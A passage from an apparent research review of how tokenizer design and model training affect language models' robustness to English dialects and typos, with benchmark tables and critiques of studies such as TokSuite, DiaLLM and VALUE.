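| 64,000 tokens | 82.8 | 66.3 | 56.4 | 23.6 | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| 128,000 tokens | 82.7 | 67.1 | 54.3 | 22.8 | 88.7 | 63.1 |
| No pre-tokenizer | 82.2 | 58.5 | 51.8 | 16.0 | 77.5 | 57.2 |
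| Each space separate | 74.2 | 65.9 | 55.0 | 22.9 | 88.9 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3's pre-tokenizer | 82.7 | 67.0 | 57.3 | 21.6 | 88.6 | 63.4 |
| Vocabulary from Twitter | 83.4 | 66.6 | 56.7 | 22.1 | 88.1 | 63.4 |

The preprint's dialect score for a vocabulary of 500 tokens, 58.7, looks like a misprint, because it repeats the row's mean. Five scores with that mean add up to 293.5, and the other four add up to 207.6, which leaves 85.9 for this one. A vocabulary this small therefore probably lowers the score by only about three points, whereas 58.7 would suggest that it makes a model nearly insensitive to dialect.

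### Dialect, or the traces of the rules?

A score of 88.8 for recognizing six varieties of English shows only that the model can recognize the changes Multi-VALUE makes to a sentence, because that program produced the dialect texts for both training and testing. One item labelled as Singapore English reads "What the best things to do in Hong Kong one?" A model could learn that an extra "one" at the end of a question indicates Singapore English and be right every time the program uses that rule. Real writing would be less consistent, and the model might do much worse on it.

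An advantage of the artificial texts is that they all start from the same collection of American sentences, so a model can't recognize Indian English from a mention of Delhi. Subject and dialect are hard to separate in real text, which is why the team gave up on predicting location.

The labels may also limit the score. If texts on which the program failed kept their dialect labels, up to 18% of the items labeled Indian or Appalachian English would be SAE, and no classifier could identify them reliably. Chicano English texts that the program left unchanged would cause the same problem. Ten of the twelve tokenizers score between 88.0 and 88.9 on this task, as one would expect if the labels capped the score regardless of tokenizer.

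Even so, the task helps to interpret the standard model's small drop in performance on GLUE-dialect. When trained on this task instead, the same pre-trained model could distinguish the dialects, so the tokenizer and pre-training had preserved the differences between them. The experiment doesn't show whether the copies trained on GLUE still represented those differences, because the team trained a separate copy for each task. Researchers could check by testing the internal representations of the GLUE-trained copies.

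A further check would be to run the dialect classifier on text that speakers wrote themselves. The gold questions for Chicano and Indian English would be a start, although a program generated most of them and speakers then approved them.

### Why a larger vocabulary might help

Average performance was highest with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens on the GLUE tasks and 64,000 on the form-based tasks. Wegmann and colleagues suggest that 32,000 tokens are enough for the common standard forms and that the additional tokens in a larger vocabulary cover less common ones, such as "teh" and "jumper". A form with its own token also has its own vector, so the model can link it directly with a group of writers or a kind of text. If the form is split into several tokens, the model has to infer from their combination that the form is unusual.

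The scores support the first part of this better than the second. Going from 500 to 32,000 tokens raises the average on the form-based tasks by 4.5 points, with the largest gains for learner errors (7.6) and register (6.3). Going from 32,000 to 64,000 adds only 0.4 points. Scores rise by 1.9 for learner errors and 1.4 for author change, but fall by 1.5 for register and barely change for authorship and dialect. At 128,000 tokens, the average is slightly below the standard model's.

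The score on clean GLUE text also rises by 3.2 points when the vocabulary grows from 500 to 32,000 tokens. Much of the gain from larger vocabularies therefore seems to be general, except on heavily misspelled text.

Some of it may come from side effects of the design:

- On most tasks the models read at most 128 tokens of each item. A vocabulary of 500 uses up that allowance after fewer words, which matters for the register texts of up to 250 words.
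- If the 750 million tokens of pre-training were counted with each model's own tokenizer, a small vocabulary also meant learning from less text.
- BERT-base stores 768 numbers for every token in its vocabulary. That comes to 0.4 million at 500 tokens and 98 million at 128,000, so the models differ considerably in size.

Wegmann and colleagues acknowledge the last of these in a footnote. All three put the small vocabulary at a disadvantage, which makes its lead on misspelled text more convincing.

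### Counting tokens

Training a model for every tokenizer is expensive, so developers often use quick measures calculated from the tokenized text alone. The simplest is the token count, the number of tokens a tokenizer uses for a given collection of texts. A low count means the tokenizer compresses the text well, and many researchers take good compression as a sign of a good tokenizer.

Rényi efficiency measures how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary. If pᵢ is the share of token i in the text and V is the size of the vocabulary, then with the usual setting of α = 2.5:

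efficiency = [log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)] / log V

The value is 1 when all tokens are equally common, and it falls when a few tokens dominate or many are rare. *Two Counterexamples to Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel* (2024) had already described two variants of byte-pair encoding for which the measure predicts performance poorly.

Wegmann and colleagues compared both measures with the scores of their trained models. They also tried a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns the task itself.

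| Measure | Correlation with GLUE scores | Correlation with form-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi efficiency | -0.20 | -0.03 |
| Token count | -0.45 | 0.37 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A higher token count is associated with lower scores on the GLUE tasks and higher scores on the form-based ones. Wegmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of task benefit from different tokenization. Whole words are convenient when a task depends on meaning, because the model doesn't have to assemble them from pieces. Smaller pieces can be useful for tasks about form, because a separate "in" makes the missing "g" of "doin" easy to spot.

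This seems to conflict with the finding on vocabulary size, since a larger vocabulary produces fewer tokens yet does better on form. The likely explanation is that the correlations leave out vocabulary size. The team notes that token counts aren't comparable between vocabularies of different sizes, so they probably compared only tokenizers with vocabularies of 32,000 tokens.

The correlation of -0.45 is still puzzling. The tokenizer without a pre-tokenizer can merge whole phrases, so it should need the fewest tokens, and it has by far the lowest GLUE scores. That alone should make the correlation more positive. Putting all tasks and versions into a single calculation could explain the negative figure. Misspelled text needs more tokens than clean text and gets lower scores with every tokenizer, so combining the two would produce a negative correlation even if all the tokenizers were equally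 good. The preprint doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the team did this. Until someone repeats the calculation within each task and version, the change of sign is weak evidence that tokenizers should differ between the two kinds of task.

### A cheaper predictor

The logistic regression takes account of the answers, which the other measures ignore. For a single text, it has one feature xᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, equal to 1 if the token occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't. It learns a weight wᵢ for each and estimates the probability of a label as:

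P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ))

Here b is a constant. Word order and repetition have no effect. For sentence pairs, each feature combines one token from the first sentence with one from the second. In the guitar example, the pair "guitar" and "instrument" could get a positive weight for entailment. For the two authorship tasks, whose texts are longer, the features show only which tokens occur in both texts and which occur in just one. When a task has more than two labels, each label has its own classifier.

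A tokenizer's token count on a collection of text is the same for every task, but a logistic regression can rank one tokenizer higher for inference and another higher for authorship. The regression also works across vocabulary sizes. Wegmann and colleagues describe the improvement over measures like Rényi efficiency as "substantial" in the published version and "significant" in the preprint.

The correlation of 0.86 may have the same weakness as the token count. The standard model scores 21.7 on learner errors and 88.8 on dialect, a gap of 67 points, while changing the tokenizer usually moves a score by only a few points. If the calculation combines tasks, the logistic regression could reach a high correlation just by scoring low on the same tasks as the language model. The correlation would then show that the regression predicts how difficult a task is, but not that it predicts which tokenizer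 to choose. The method is also limited to tasks with fixed labels, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's written answers.

### A second set of models

Wegmann and colleagues trained only one model per tokenizer. They compared pairs of models with McNemar's test, which checks whether the number of items only the first model got right differs from the number only the second got right by more than chance would produce. With tens of thousands of test items, quite small differences can be statistically significant. But the test doesn't account for variation between training runs, and Xie and colleagues' retrained BERT models suggest that a new random seed could reverse a small gap. Wegmann and colleagues also pre-trained each model from scratch, which adds another source of random variation.

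In their appendix, they come close to repeating the experiment by training another set of models with the same design on books and web pages, which they expected to vary less in spelling and grammar than the mixture. The table compares the averages for the settings behind their main claims. "GLUE" is the average of the original, typo and dialect versions.

| Tokenizer | First set: GLUE | First set: form | Second set: GLUE | Second set: form |
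|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.6 | 63.2 | 76.9 | 64.3 |
| 64,000 tokens | 76.3 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3's pre-tokenizer | 76.0 | 63.4 | 77.1 | 63.5 |

In the first set, a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens and Llama 3's pre-tokenizer are each slightly better than the standard tokenizer on the form-based tasks and slightly worse on GLUE. In the second set, both are better on GLUE, and neither is better on the form-based tasks. The advantage of a Twitter vocabulary on the form-based tasks also disappears in the second set, where the Twitter model scores 63.0 and the Wikipedia model 63.7.

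Wegmann and colleagues attribute the changes to a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizers' vocabularies and the text used to train the models. A larger vocabulary would then help because more of its tokens appear in the pre-training text. This may be right, but differences of half a point between single runs could reverse by chance. The advice to choose a larger vocabulary for tasks that depend on form needs testing with several runs per tokenizer before anyone relies on it.

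The larger effects are more stable. The model with a 500-token vocabulary again does best on misspelled text, scoring 72.8 against 69.2 for the standard model, and again does worse on clean text. The model without a pre-tokenizer comes last on both kinds of task. Treating each space as a separate token lowers authorship scores by 8.5 points in the first set and 7.1 in the second. The cause of this drop is unclear. That tokenizer makes texts longer, but so does a 500-token vocabulary, which lowers scores by only about four points.

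The main conclusion about tokenizers, that the pre-tokenizer matters most, depends heavily on the model without a pre-tokenizer. In the first set, the GLUE averages for the five pre-tokenizer options span 8.3 points. Excluding that model reduces the span to 0.9, about the same as the 1.0 for vocabulary size. On the form-based tasks, excluding it reduces the span from 6.2 points to 2.0, compared with 4.9 for vocabulary size. For a developer choosing between the usual pre-tokenizers, vocabulary size may well matter more than which one they choose.

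Pre-training on less varied text also didn't make the standard model less robust. It lost 12.4 points on typos and 1.7 on dialect in the second set, compared with 13.3 and 2.0 in the first. The books and web pages may still have contained enough informal writing, or the rewritten texts may not closely resemble either collection.

These effects may be smaller in modern systems. Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Text Compression* that the choice of tokenizer has negligible effects on English tasks. *Broken Tokens?* reports that instruction-tuned models keep up to 93.4% of their performance when their input is tokenized at random.

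## Generative models on dialect and misspelled input

Wegmann and colleagues fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of a task before testing it. Researchers usually skip this training with generative models, the kind behind chatbots. They give the model a prompt containing the item and perhaps an instruction, then either read its answer or check which of the permitted answers it assigns the highest probability. A fall in score can then come from the prompt or the model's earlier training data, as well as from difficulty with the dialect or the typos.

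### What else affects a prompted score

Fine-tuning teaches a model a task's labels and the boundaries between them. A prompted model has to infer these from the prompt, and on GLUE it often does badly. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) reports prompted GLUE averages of 68.4 for Qwen3-8B and 52.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, while the much smaller RoBERTa averaged 83.5 after fine-tuning in Held and colleagues' study. The averages may cover slightly different tasks, but RoBERTa scored higher because it had learned which answers GLUE expects, not because it understands English better.

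Prompt formatting also affects scores. *Brittlebench* put spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompts of six multiple-choice tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the worst of these changes lowered its score by 21.6 points on average, while the worst word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces between words, lowered it by 9.4. For Claude Opus 4.5, the drops were 1.9 and 6.5 points. A single alteration of any kind changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, so a ranking by robustness to dialect from one prompt may not hold with another.

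The same team measures instability in a way that counts changes in both directions. Let Y be 1 if the model answers an item correctly in a given version and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of Y over all items and versions has two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between items + average variance within items

An item adds nothing to the second part if the model gets every version right or every version wrong, and adds the most if the model gets half of them right. The second part makes up more than a quarter of the total for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and about half for most of the open models. The team ran each version only once, so some of this may be random variation unrelated to wording.

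Prior exposure is harder to measure. GLUE's training and development items have been on the web with their answers since 2018, and a model may have memorized some of them. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 items without memorization in both SAE and a dialect, and another 10 only because it memorized the answers with the original wording. If it can no longer answer those 10 after they are rewritten in the dialect, its score falls from 90 to 80 even though the dialect caused no difficulty. Memorization can also hide difficulty with the dialect if the model still gives the memorized answer to a rewritten item. Rewriting the same items just as heavily in SAE would help separate the effects of memorization and dialect, and using new items would avoid the problem. Painter and colleagues did neither for GLUE.

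Training text contains dialect and common typos, so a model may handle those typos well because they appeared often in training. This helps users who make them, but good results on common typos are a poor guide to performance on varieties that people seldom write down.

### TokSuite: fourteen tokenizers, one training recipe

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) controls for training data by comparing fourteen models trained from scratch on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. The models each have about one billion parameters, share the same architecture and starting weights, and differ only in their tokenizers. The tokenizers come from existing systems, and their vocabularies range from 259 tokens for ByT5, which processes raw bytes, to about 256,000 for Gemma 2. Wegmann and colleagues changed one tokenizer setting at a time in their BERT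 experiment, whereas the *TokSuite* tokenizers differ in several settings at once, so a good result doesn't show which setting is responsible.

The main test has 40 very easy questions in the form of unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", with four possible endings. The team kept questions that most of the models could answer. Native speakers then wrote altered versions by hand. The measure is the relative drop, which is the loss of accuracy divided by the accuracy on the original questions. A model that falls from 95% to 81% has a relative drop of 14 / 95, or about 15%, which is the average for English typos. The table shows six of the fourteen tokenizers, with relative drops in the last four columns.

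| Tokenizer | Accuracy on original English | Typos | Keyboard errors | Historical spelling | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 88% | 8% | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 100% | 8% | 12% | 25% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 | 97% | 14% | 17% | 31% | 5% |
| ByT5 | 90% | 17% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 | 95% | 23% | 20% | 32% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 24% | 13% | 8% | 0% |
| Average of all 14 | 95% | 15% | 18% | 20% | 4% |

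Typos cause the same drop in accuracy for TokenMonster and Llama 3.2, but TokenMonster is less accurate on correctly spelled questions. With these drops, TokenMonster would answer about 81% of the misspelled questions correctly and Llama 3.2 about 92%. Altıntaş and colleagues stress the robustness of ByT5, which is strong across languages but slightly below average on English typos.

The scores in each column are too noisy to rank the tokenizers. The English set has 1,180 examples spread over 42 kinds of change, or about 28 per kind, so a single answer can move a score by three or four points. The team also retrained the Llama 3.2 version from two other random starting points. Its relative drop on English noise, a category that combines typos, keyboard errors and similar damage, was 9% in two of the three runs and 14% in the other. The fourteen tokenizers differ by only nine points in that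 category, from 10% to 19%.

"Linguistic variety", another category in the benchmark, has an average drop of 12%. Its dialect items are only in Farsi (30%), Turkish (15%) and Italian (12%). The English items use historical spellings such as "capitall", similar words and equivalent expressions. In English, grammatical errors cause a much smaller drop than spelling errors, 4% against 14%, probably because they leave most tokens intact. These grammatical errors are typical of learners, so the 4% is not an estimate for dialect grammar.

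Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size or training. The average performance drop supports this, since it shrank only from 26% to 22% when they enlarged the model with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer from 300 million to seven billion parameters. But that average includes categories that nearly every model handles badly, such as text in decorative Unicode characters. On English noise alone, the drop shrank from 20% to 9%, a bigger difference than the one between the best and worst tokenizers. Longer training probably helps too. The publicly released Qwen3-8B did slightly better on noisy English questions than on clean ones, while the small model with the same tokenizer did 16% worse.

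### Typos and larger models

On harder tasks, model size predicts robustness less reliably. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang et al., 2024) found that larger models in the Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 families were more robust to typos but still lost accuracy. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relationship between size and robustness. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, Phi-4 lost the most accuracy, 9.8%, while the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which probably had less accuracy to lose, improved slightly.

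Accuracy on clean text doesn't predict robustness well. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what a user wanted from a short request. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean text, at 71.8%, but with typos its accuracy fell by nearly nine times as many points as Qwen2.5-7B's. The test used 500 requests and only one random set of typos, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

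Some losses on arithmetic occur because typos change the problem. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* swapped neighboring characters in problems that four open models had solved. When a swap affected a number, 77% of the right answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. A number with two digits swapped is still a number, so the model cannot recover the original, and its answer is marked wrong only because the answer key is for the original problem. The 33% is therefore better evidence of real trouble with typos. MulTypo avoids this problem by leaving numbers unchanged. One of the four tests behind GPT-5.4's average loss of 14.7 points is arithmetic, and altered numbers probably account for some of that loss.

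Correcting the input first helped older systems in Náplava and colleagues' experiments, but it was unreliable here. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama 3.1 8B lost to keyboard errors on BoolQ, but it slightly increased the loss from swapped letters. Asking the model to repair the text reduced its BoolQ accuracy from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Step-by-step reasoning helps only a little. In *Brittlebench*, typos, deleted common words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points without such reasoning and 2.4 points with it.

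### Knowledge questions in six dialects

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (October 2025) is a larger test of prompted models on English dialects. It tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini on about 33,000 questions from BoolQ, SciQ (school science) and MMLU (57 subjects from accounting to religion). The team used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the questions in six dialects and left the answers and any passages in SAE.

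The published drops compare a model's score on the questions Multi-VALUE altered for each dialect with its SAE score on all questions. For Chicano English, Multi-VALUE altered 6,772 of 11,672 MMLU questions, and these were harder than the rest. GPT-4o mini got 65.4% of them right in Chicano English and 71.5% of the full set right in SAE, so the published drop is 6.1 points, the largest for any dialect. But it got 66.5% of the same 6,772 questions right in SAE, so the drop on matching questions is 1.1 points, the smallest of the six.

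The next table gives GPT-4o mini's drops on matched questions, calculated from the published counts, beside its flip rates.

| Dialect | BoolQ: drop in points | BoolQ: flip rate | MMLU: drop in points | MMLU: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 1.1 | 3.3% | 1.1 | 4.8% |
| Appalachian English | 2.1 | 5.2% | 1.2 | 6.2% |
| Southern English | 2.1 | 5.2% | 1.3 | 7.6% |
| AAE | 1.9 | 5.0% | 1.9 | 7.7% |
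| Indian English | 2.3 | 6.4% | 2.7 | 9.2% |
| Singapore English | 3.2 | 7.7% | 2.8 | 11.2% |

On SciQ, where GPT-4o mini gets almost 98% right in Standard American English, no dialect lowered its score by more than 1.6 points. Singapore English produced the largest drop on all three tests, as it did when Ziems and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa.

The team reports a reduction in accuracy of up to 20%, but that figure is a flip rate. Gemma 2B has the highest flip rate, 21.6% for Singapore English on MMLU, yet its accuracy was 34.1% in both SAE and Singapore English. About 855 right answers became wrong, and about as many wrong answers became right. With four options per question, 34% is not far above guessing, and many of those answers might have changed after any rewording. The team focuses on questions answered correctly in SAE because a model that then gets them wrong in dialect is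 failing at something it can otherwise do. That argument is stronger for GPT-4o mini, which answers most questions correctly, than for a model that is often guessing.

### Which rules cost the most

The team also applied grammatical rules one at a time. The table shows some of the rules that reduced performance the most, averaged over models and tests. The last column gives each drop multiplied by the share of all questions that the rule can change.

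| Rule | Dialects | Questions affected | Loss on those questions | Loss over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "it" | AAE, Appalachian, Singapore | 1,629 | 3.1 points | 0.2 |
| "Can or not?" at the end | Singapore | 3,759 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| "Give" passive | Singapore | 895 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Phrase moved to the front | Indian | 14,760 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| "Y'all" | AAE, Appalachian, Southern | 1,377 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
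| Dropped prepositions | Singapore | 28,036 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| "Is" or "are" dropped before a noun phrase | AAE, Singapore | 5,911 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The team singles out existential "it", the omission of "is" or "are", and "y'all", which each account for 64% to 85% of the loss in the American dialects. But those percentages cover only questions that the rule can change and that the model answered correctly in SAE. Existential "it" applies to one question in twenty. Summed over all questions, the unrounded losses from the three rules make up roughly 0.4 of the 1.4 points lost on average in AAE. Rules with a small effect on each question can matter more because they apply often, as dropping prepositions does in Singapore English.

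These sums ignore interactions between rules, which can be large. On 4,452 questions where three common Singapore English rules all apply, the losses from applying each rule separately add up to 1.2 points, but the loss from applying all three together is 2.0 points.

Existential "it", which turns "is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid" into "is it a difference between...", also raises a problem of validity. Some of the AAE speakers who checked VALUE objected to this use of "it" in questions, and this study uses only questions. The rule that lowers performance the most in the table may therefore partly measure how models respond to sentences that many speakers wouldn't use.

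### DiaLLM: understanding, recognizing and producing a dialect

A robust model can answer a dialect speaker's question and still be unable to identify the dialect or write in it. Painter and colleagues tested all three abilities. They continued training Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on about 20 million tokens of spoken and written English in 18 varieties, taken from the International Corpus of English. They then trained the models to follow instructions, using either ordinary answers or answers that Multi-VALUE had rewritten in Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

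The next table covers the models that learned from ordinary answers. In the "Identification" test, the model labels a text as British, American or generic English. The gap is the GLUE score minus the VALUE score.

| Model | Stage | GLUE | VALUE | Gap | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before | 68.4 | 56.1 | 12.3 | 56.4 |
| | after the corpus | 59.1 | 50.3 | 8.8 | 61.3 |
| | after instruction training | 64.0 | 65.6 | -1.6 | 64.9 |
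| Llama | before | 52.9 | 43.2 | 9.7 | 38.9 |
| | after the corpus | 46.6 | 38.8 | 7.8 | 40.6 |
| | after instruction training | 49.3 | 43.8 | 5.5 | 59.3 |
| Gemma | before | 62.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 | 59.4 |
| | after the corpus | 50.6 | 42.3 | 8.3 | 35.1 |
| | after instruction training | 50.8 | 43.7 | 7.1 | 26.4 |

Training on varied English lowered the VALUE score of all three models. It lowered their GLUE scores even more, so they had probably become worse at prompted tasks in general rather than at dialect in particular. The gap between the two scores shrank at every stage, but for Llama and Gemma this was mostly because GLUE fell. Only Qwen ended with a clearly higher VALUE score than it started with.

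The gap is also suspiciously large. RoBERTa lost about a point on most tasks in VALUE, while the prompted models start 10 to 12 points lower on VALUE than on GLUE, and Qwen finishes higher on VALUE. The two averages may not cover the same tasks or use the same prompts, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much AAE lowers scores.

VALUE also tests AAE, which is not one of the three target varieties, so Painter and colleagues treat gains on it as a sign of broad robustness, not of better performance on Australian, Indian or British English. The identification test is similarly limited because it offers no Australian or Indian label.

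Two speakers of each variety judged the models' writing by comparing Llama's answers to 25 casual prompts, without knowing which version had written each answer. The last column below shows how often they found the dialect-trained version more dialectal than the one trained on ordinary answers, excluding ties.

| Llama's instruction training | VALUE | Identification | Judged more dialectal |
|---|---|---|---|
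| Ordinary answers | 43.8 | 59.3 | – |
| Australian | 45.4 | 68.0 | 48% |
| Indian | 48.3 | 64.8 | 84% |
| Northern British | 45.7 | 50.6 | 87% |

The three abilities do not always improve together. All of them improved with Indian English. With Northern British English, Llama's writing became much more dialectal, but its identification score fell by nearly nine points, even though the identification test includes a British label. With Australian English, identification improved by about the same amount, and the judges noticed no difference in the writing. The writing result is weak because agreement between the two Australian judges was close to chance.

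Painter and colleagues also tried to increase the dialect in the output by rewarding it. They trained a classifier to estimate pᵢ, the probability that an answer contains feature i from eWAVE, and calculated a dialect score:

D = log(1 + Σ pᵢ)

The reward gave this score 80% of the weight and split the rest between two measures of whether the meaning had stayed the same. GRPO raised feature density most but did not make Llama's answers more convincing to the speakers. When they had to choose among three methods, they most often picked DPO for Indian and Northern British English. DPO learns directly from pairs of rewritten and standard answers, without the reward. eWAVE records which features occur in a variety, not which ones make a text sound like it, so adding more of them may not produce a recognizable dialect. One of Qwen's answers in Northern British English contained the phrase "align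 with me core values".

The team concludes that this last stage of training changes a model's writing but hardly affects its benchmark scores, though there are large exceptions. In the models that had learned from ordinary answers, GRPO lowered Llama's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 45.6 to 30.7 and raised Qwen's from 53.7 to 73.0. In the dialect-trained models, GRPO mostly had little effect, but DPO raised Llama's VALUE score by 1.0 to 2.7 points and lowered Qwen's by 2.5 to 5.9. Nobody judged Qwen's writing, so it is unknown whether Qwen became more dialectal as its score on AAE fell.

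### The newest models on dialect

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested models on 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with speakers of African American English (AAE). Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning detected dialect features best, with an F1 of 0.91, but produced the least AAE when continuing the conversation. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini without reasoning also used less AAE than the speakers did.

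*DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify varieties such as Canadian, Nigerian and Philippine English, scoring about 0.70 against about 0.33 for Qwen3-8B. The team argues that a model that can't tell which variety a user speaks can't reliably understand the request. But a model can be robust to a variety without being able to name it, just as many people can understand a Canadian without recognizing where the speaker is from.

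Dialect studies have tested models from as late as 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and mostly measure how well models recognize or produce a dialect. The October 2025 study of knowledge questions tested no model newer than GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The newest model tested on typos is GPT-5.4, from 2026. There appear to be no published dialect or typo results for the strongest models of late 2026, whose losses may be smaller or larger than those measured in older models.

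## What the benchmarks share and how far their scores can be trusted

All of these benchmarks reuse existing standard English tests and mostly keep the original answers. They differ in where the variation comes from and in what people checked afterward.

| Benchmark | Source of the variation | Method of rewriting | Human checking | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALUE | studies of AAE grammar; tweets | 11 rules and a word list | speakers judged the grammar changes and edited a gold set | task scores; flip rate per feature |
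| Multi-VALUE | the eWAVE atlas | rules for 189 features | speakers of ten varieties judged the changes | task scores; relative drop |
| AAVENUE | what GPT-4o-mini learned in training; three examples | translation by the model | ten speakers rated how well the texts reflect AAE | accuracy |
| TextFlint's typos | random edits, a misspelling list, neighboring keys, look-alikes | a program edits single words | raters scored plausibility and grammaticality | task scores |
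| AdvGLUE | edits that made models fail | automatic search; some older hard items | five people did the task on each automatic rewrite | accuracy |
| GLUE-typo | TextFlint | two of TextFlint's methods | TextFlint's ratings | average over four tasks |
| GLUE-dialect | Multi-VALUE | rules for one of five dialects, chosen at random | Multi-VALUE's validation | average over four tasks |

A speaker who accepts a rewritten sentence as good African American English hasn't confirmed that the original answer is still correct. Of these benchmarks, only AdvGLUE had people do the task on the rewritten text and discarded items for which they chose a different label. The others keep the original answer, and how safe that is depends on the task.

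### Label preservation, task by task

CoLA is the worst case because its task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. VALUE turns "She studies linguistics" into "She study linguistics" and keeps the label "acceptable", which is right for AAE but wrong for SAE. Suppose CoLA also contains "She study linguistics" as an example of a faulty verb. The rule would leave it unchanged, so the AAE version would contain the same sentence twice, once labelled "acceptable" and once "unacceptable", and no model could get both items right.

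GLUE-dialect was right to drop CoLA, which VALUE kept even though its team couldn't decide how to make a gold version. RoBERTa lost only 0.7 points on VALUE's version of CoLA, but this doesn't show that the labels are still correct. Ziems and colleagues report that the word list changed 51% of the CoLA sentences, while no single grammar rule changed more than 17%. A word-list change such as "wit" for "with" doesn't change a sentence's grammar. When Held and colleagues used Multi-VALUE's much larger set of AAE rules, RoBERTa's CoLA score fell by 44 points.

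Sentiment labels are more likely to stay correct, since praise usually remains praise in any dialect. Some forms express feeling themselves, though. "Cooool" is more enthusiastic than "cool", so a program that removes the extra letters tones down the review. That rarely matters in SST-2, which has only two labels, but it could change a rating on a five-point scale. A program can also add emphasis. VALUE has a rule that inserts "ass", which can intensify an adjective in AAE, as in "some random-ass bar". If "a slow but pretty film" becomes "a slow-ass but pretty film", a reader could reasonably decide that the review is now negative.

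In inference tasks, an added negative can cause an error because the model misreads the dialect or because the conversion program changed the sentence's meaning, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. In one VALUE hypothesis, about how much the areas of a single state can differ, the program produced the wording "not see no resemblance". In AAE, "not" and "no" express a single negation in this sentence, so the label "neutral" still holds, and RoBERTa was wrong to answer "contradiction". But in the item with "not to perform no analyses", the program misapplied the rule and may have changed what the sentence claims. Somebody has to read the failed items to find out how many of the errors are the model's.

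Paraphrase items are vulnerable to typos because a single word can separate two questions. "How do I waterproof a boat?" and "How do I waterproof a boot?" are not duplicates. If a program replaces the "a" in "boat" with "o", the questions become identical, but the label is still "not duplicate". If it deletes the third letter of both words, both become "bot", and nobody can tell what either question is about. A typo in "waterproof" would do no harm. TextFlint makes the problem slightly worse because it skips very common words, which concentrates the typos on the words most likely to distinguish the questions.

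The similarity ratings in STS-B should be the easiest answers to make wrong, since even a slight change of meaning can change the correct rating. The small drop in scores on VALUE's version of that task is weak evidence that the ratings are still correct. VALUE's word list changed only 2% of the STS-B items, if the published share is right, compared with at least 50% in every other task, and the unchanged items make the average drop smaller.

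### Typos and dialect after tokenization

Even with perfect labels, a score on artificial variation may not predict how a model handles real variation. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (August 2026), Srivastava and Chiang compared how the two kinds of variation affect tokens in German, Italian and Arabic. They took standard sentences with matching dialect versions and made a misspelled version of the standard text, with one character edit in 25% of the words. The table shows how Llama 2's tokenizer split each version.

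| Language | Tokens per word: standard | Dialect | Misspelled | Words in three or more tokens: standard | Dialect | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.78 | 1.88 | 1.96 | 49% | 57% | 56% |
| Italian | 1.82 | 2.14 | 1.98 | 51% | 75% | 57% |
| Arabic | 5.43 | 5.46 | 5.48 | 99% | 99% | 98% |

Srivastava and Chiang conclude that the artificial changes broadly reproduce those in dialect text. That conclusion is fair for German, whose dialects in these data differ from the standard largely in spelling. In Italian, the typos produced only half of the dialect's increase in tokens per word and a quarter of its increase in heavily split words. The Arabic results are weak evidence either way, because this tokenizer already splits standard Arabic almost into single characters.

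Similar tokenization doesn't guarantee similar accuracy. Srivastava and Chiang trained simple classifiers on Llama 2's internal representations of standard text, then tested them on standard and dialect text. For German requests to a digital assistant, the classifiers identified what the user wanted 94.2% of the time in the standard language and an average of 61.1% of the time across three dialects. For Italian, accuracy was 93.0% in the standard language and 70.4% in Neapolitan. Accuracy in classifying Arabic text by topic fell less, from 77.5% to 73.9%.

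Learning to cope with typos transfers to real dialect, most clearly where the dialect differs in spelling. Further training on clean web text raised the German dialect score from 61.1% to 65.4%, while training on text with random character edits raised it to 71.2%. The advantage of misspelled over clean text was 5.8 points in German, 2.4 in Italian and 0.8 in Arabic. Random edits gave the best dialect result in six of the nine combinations of language and task, but did worse than clean text in two others. The German result was still 24 points below the score on standard text, so most of the difficulty remained.

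Training on random edits tended to help more when the model's representations of standard and dialect sentences became more alike (a correlation of 0.81). That similarity helps with tasks about meaning but could hurt a task such as authorship verification, which depends on keeping the difference. Anyone who trains a model this way should therefore also test its sensitivity to variation.

### Reasoning questions rewritten by AAE speakers

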